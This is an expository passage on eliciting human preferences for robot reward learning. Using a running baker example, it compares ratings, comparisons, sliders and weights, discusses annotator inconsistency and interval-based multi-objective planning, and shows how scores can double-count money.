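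After 20 questions in a simulated driving task, the slider improved the match between learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but the simulated users behaved as the model assumed. Wilde and colleagues then asked two groups, of 18 and 14 people, to teach a robot how to serve a drink, with ten questions per method. Weights learned from sliders predicted people's further slider answers better than weights learned from choices did. But participants liked the resulting trajectories from both methods about equally, and they found choices slightly easier to give.

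People also used the slider less precisely than the simulated users did. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. With errors that large, the baker's score of 0.2 in favour of B would favour C instead about a quarter of the time.

Rating one trajectory at a time is faster than comparing two. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and that they considered comparing more demanding. In the two tasks with a measurable reward, simulated robots learned about as well from the ratings as from the comparisons, or better. These ratings were only "good" or "bad", so there were no distances between scores to interpret. When one of the researchers tried two to eight categories, learning went best with three to seven. A baker who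 scores out of 1,000 is therefore unlikely to give the robot a hundred times as much information as one who scores out of 10.

More recent work goes further in treating ratings as an order. The 2023 method divides the range of predicted returns into one band per category and pulls each trajectory's predicted return towards the middle of its band. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, require only that trajectories in a higher category get higher predicted returns. Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks. They chose to use between 4 and 12 categories, and often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned nearly the same reward. In both tasks, agents learned faster and earned more reward with the new method.

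This is a reason to be cautious about the gaps between scores, although the two methods also differ in other ways. But the robot can't get an exchange rate between scores and its rewards and costs from a ranking alone.

Ratings also can't separate the best options if many of them get the highest score, as may happen. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining ratings with comparisons. Its model gives every option a hidden value. A comparison depends on the difference between two hidden values, and a rating depends on how far one value lies above or below a neutral level, which the model learns. In tests on synthetic data, asking for both gave better results than spending the same effort on either alone, provided that the order of the best options mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those options. A baker with 200 possible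 rounds could score them all quickly and then compare the best few.

### When the answer depends on the question

People's ratings don't always match their choices. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate a language model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and choices didn't match in 58% of 500 comparisons. This includes pairs that tied on the ratings but not in the choice, so fewer than 58% were complete reversals. The mismatches tended to involve answers that people saw as close in quality.

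Annotators seemed to reward denser answers when rating and more accurate ones when choosing between two answers. This affected which training method looked better. When people judged by choosing, the model trained on comparisons beat the original by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the comparison model led the original by 4 points and the ratings model led it by 5.

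Some answers may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Other people have no settled view and form one when asked, so the wording or order of the options can change it. In data on harmful and harmless prompts and on model answers, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

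Inconsistent annotators therefore don't simply cancel each other out. But the remaining annotators' verdicts aren't necessarily better, because people can be consistent about the wrong thing. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the options. They add that genuine preferences also tend to predict people's actual choices.

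Even a careful person's standards can drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a paper on labelling tweets, recommends starting each new batch with a few items from the training batch to detect this. The baker could rescore A and C every month. If they went from 9 and 2 to 8 and 1, every score would probably have fallen by a point, which changes no ranking by weighted sum but could push a round below a minimum score. If A fell to 7 while C stayed at 2, the same difference in preference would span five points instead of seven, so a rate of 5 euros per point would have to rise to 7 euros.

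### What a weight depends on

As with swing weights, a weight expresses an exchange rate only for a particular range. If the range of returns doubles from 50 to 100 euros and the baker's preferences stay the same, the weight on the score has to fall from one half to one third to keep the rate at 7.14 euros per point.

In an experiment published in 1993, the decision analysts von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjust their weights too little when a range changes. A baker who kept the weight at one half would give the robot a rate of 14.29 and get A instead of B. A baker who made half of the needed adjustment, to about 0.42, would give it a rate of 10.2. B would still win, but narrowly, because A overtakes it at 11.67. A designer can check whether people adjust too little by asking for weights under two different ranges and converting both answers into euros per point.

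The form of the question matters too. Suppose the baker cares somewhat more about the 7-point swing than about the 50-euro swing, and answers in one of three ways.

| Answer | Weight on score | Euros per point | Best round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates their importance 5 and 4 out of 5 | 0.56 | 8.93 | B |
| Divides 100 points into 60 and 40 | 0.60 | 10.71 | B |
| Calls the score "moderately more important", which a common nine-point scale counts as 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 21.43 | A |

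All three answers could come from the same mild opinion. The numbers differ because each method gives people different numbers to choose from, and a 1-to-5 rating scale can't express a ratio above 5.

### Planning with a range of weights

A planner can keep several of these answers instead of picking one. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues asked 100 people online about a robot that should travel a short distance, avoid risk and collect packages. Each person stated weights directly, rated the importance of each objective, compared the objectives by name, and compared routes that were each best for one objective. The lowest and highest results for each objective became the ends of an interval. The paper doesn't report how far apart the four methods' results were, so it doesn't establish how much the choice of method matters.

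Their planner works in three steps:

1. It finds the most extreme sets of weights that fit the intervals.
2. It computes the best policy for each set and notes the lowest and highest expected total on every objective.
3. It looks for a plan that rules out as few actions as possible while keeping every objective within those limits.

The resulting plan may allow several actions in the same state. In one example, a rescue robot must reach a victim without passing too many fires. The weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and the weight on risk between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the weights must add up to 1, the extremes are 0.5 for each, or 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for risk. The first gives a route averaging 6.66 road blocks and 1.12 fire zones, and the second gives one with 8.89 road blocks and no fires. The plan allows both, so the robot has an alternative if an action is blocked.

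The planner solved a problem with 113,901 states in under a minute, but found no plan within an hour for another with 12,475. In the user study, people chose the route based on their own weights over an arbitrary one only 63% of the time. They found a plan with several allowed routes more informative than a single route in 71% of cases, but didn't significantly prefer it.

The limits apply to each objective separately, so they can allow poor options. If B is best at one extreme of the baker's weights and C is best at the other, the limits allow any score from 2 to 6 and any return from 55 to 70 euros. A round that scored 2 and earned 55 euros would pass, even though both B and C dominate it.

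The intervals also can't correct an error that all the answers share. In the rescue example, the planner multiplies the weights by raw numbers of road blocks and fire zones, so measuring distance in metres instead of blocks would change the plan. Three of the four elicitation methods ask about the objectives in general, so people could give the same answers whichever unit the planner used. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) instead has an expert compare concrete outcomes, such as small changes from a reference state. As in Bouyssou and Pirlot's method, the answers become linear inequalities, so the expert doesn't have to say how important an objective is.

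### Counting money twice

Even a reliable score can mislead the robot if it already includes the money. Suppose a point of liking is worth 5 euros to the baker, so rounds A to D are worth 65, 85, 80 and 65 euros overall. If the designer asks how good each round is without saying what to leave out, the baker might give one point for every 10 euros of overall value. The scores would then be 6.5, 8.5, 8 and 6.5, and the robot could simply run B, the round with the highest score.

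If the robot instead converts these scores at 10 euros per point and adds the net return, the totals are 85, 140, 150 and 105, so it runs C. It has counted the return twice. In general, if

score = a × liking + b × net return

then adding r × score to the net return gives each euro a weight of 1 + rb instead of 1. Here b is 0.1 and r is 10, so each euro counts double.

Costs cause the same problem. In the slider study, Wilde and colleagues told participants to consider the robot's speed along with the drink and the path. A designer who learned a reward from their answers and then added a cost for every second would penalise slowness twice. The added cost would be justified only if time also mattered for a reason the participants had left out, such as the wait for the next customer.

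To detect double counting, the designer can ask the baker, "If this round had earned 20 euros more but otherwise gone the same, would you give it a higher score?" If the baker says no, the score leaves money out and the robot can add the score and the return. If the baker would raise the score by two points, the score includes money at 10 euros per point. The designer can then use the scores alone, or subtract a tenth of the return from each score. Subtracting leaves 4.5 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 2.5 for D, which are half the baker's original scores for liking. The designer can test for time in the same way, by asking about a round that took ten minutes less.

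The baker may not notice that money affects the scores, so it is safer to have the baker score the same round twice, some days apart, with different takings each time.

### What each method needs from the baker

Some methods work with rough answers, while others need scores that few people may be able to give.

| Method | What the answers must provide |
| --- | --- |
| Treating scores as fading advice | Useful hints, since mistakes mainly slow learning |
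| Pareto front, strict order, or best score above a minimum return | A reliable order |
| ELECTRE or the simplest form of PROMETHEE | A reliable order, and weights that work like votes |
| Lexicographic order with slack | A reliable order, and meaningful gaps near the top |
| Range normalisation or z-scores | Equal gaps along the whole scale, and weights that fit its spread |
| Adding at a stated rate | Equal gaps, a rate in euros per point, and scores that leave money out |
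| Weighted product | A true zero, meaningful ratios, and scores that leave money out |

A method that needs only the order of the scores isn't always safer, because people are least consistent about options that are close together. B scores only one point more than D. If the baker gave D a 7 on another day, B would no longer dominate D, and a robot that used the Pareto front would have to offer both. A robot that converted points to euros before adding would still run B at any rate between 4 and 10 euros per point, because D would overtake B only above 15 euros per point.
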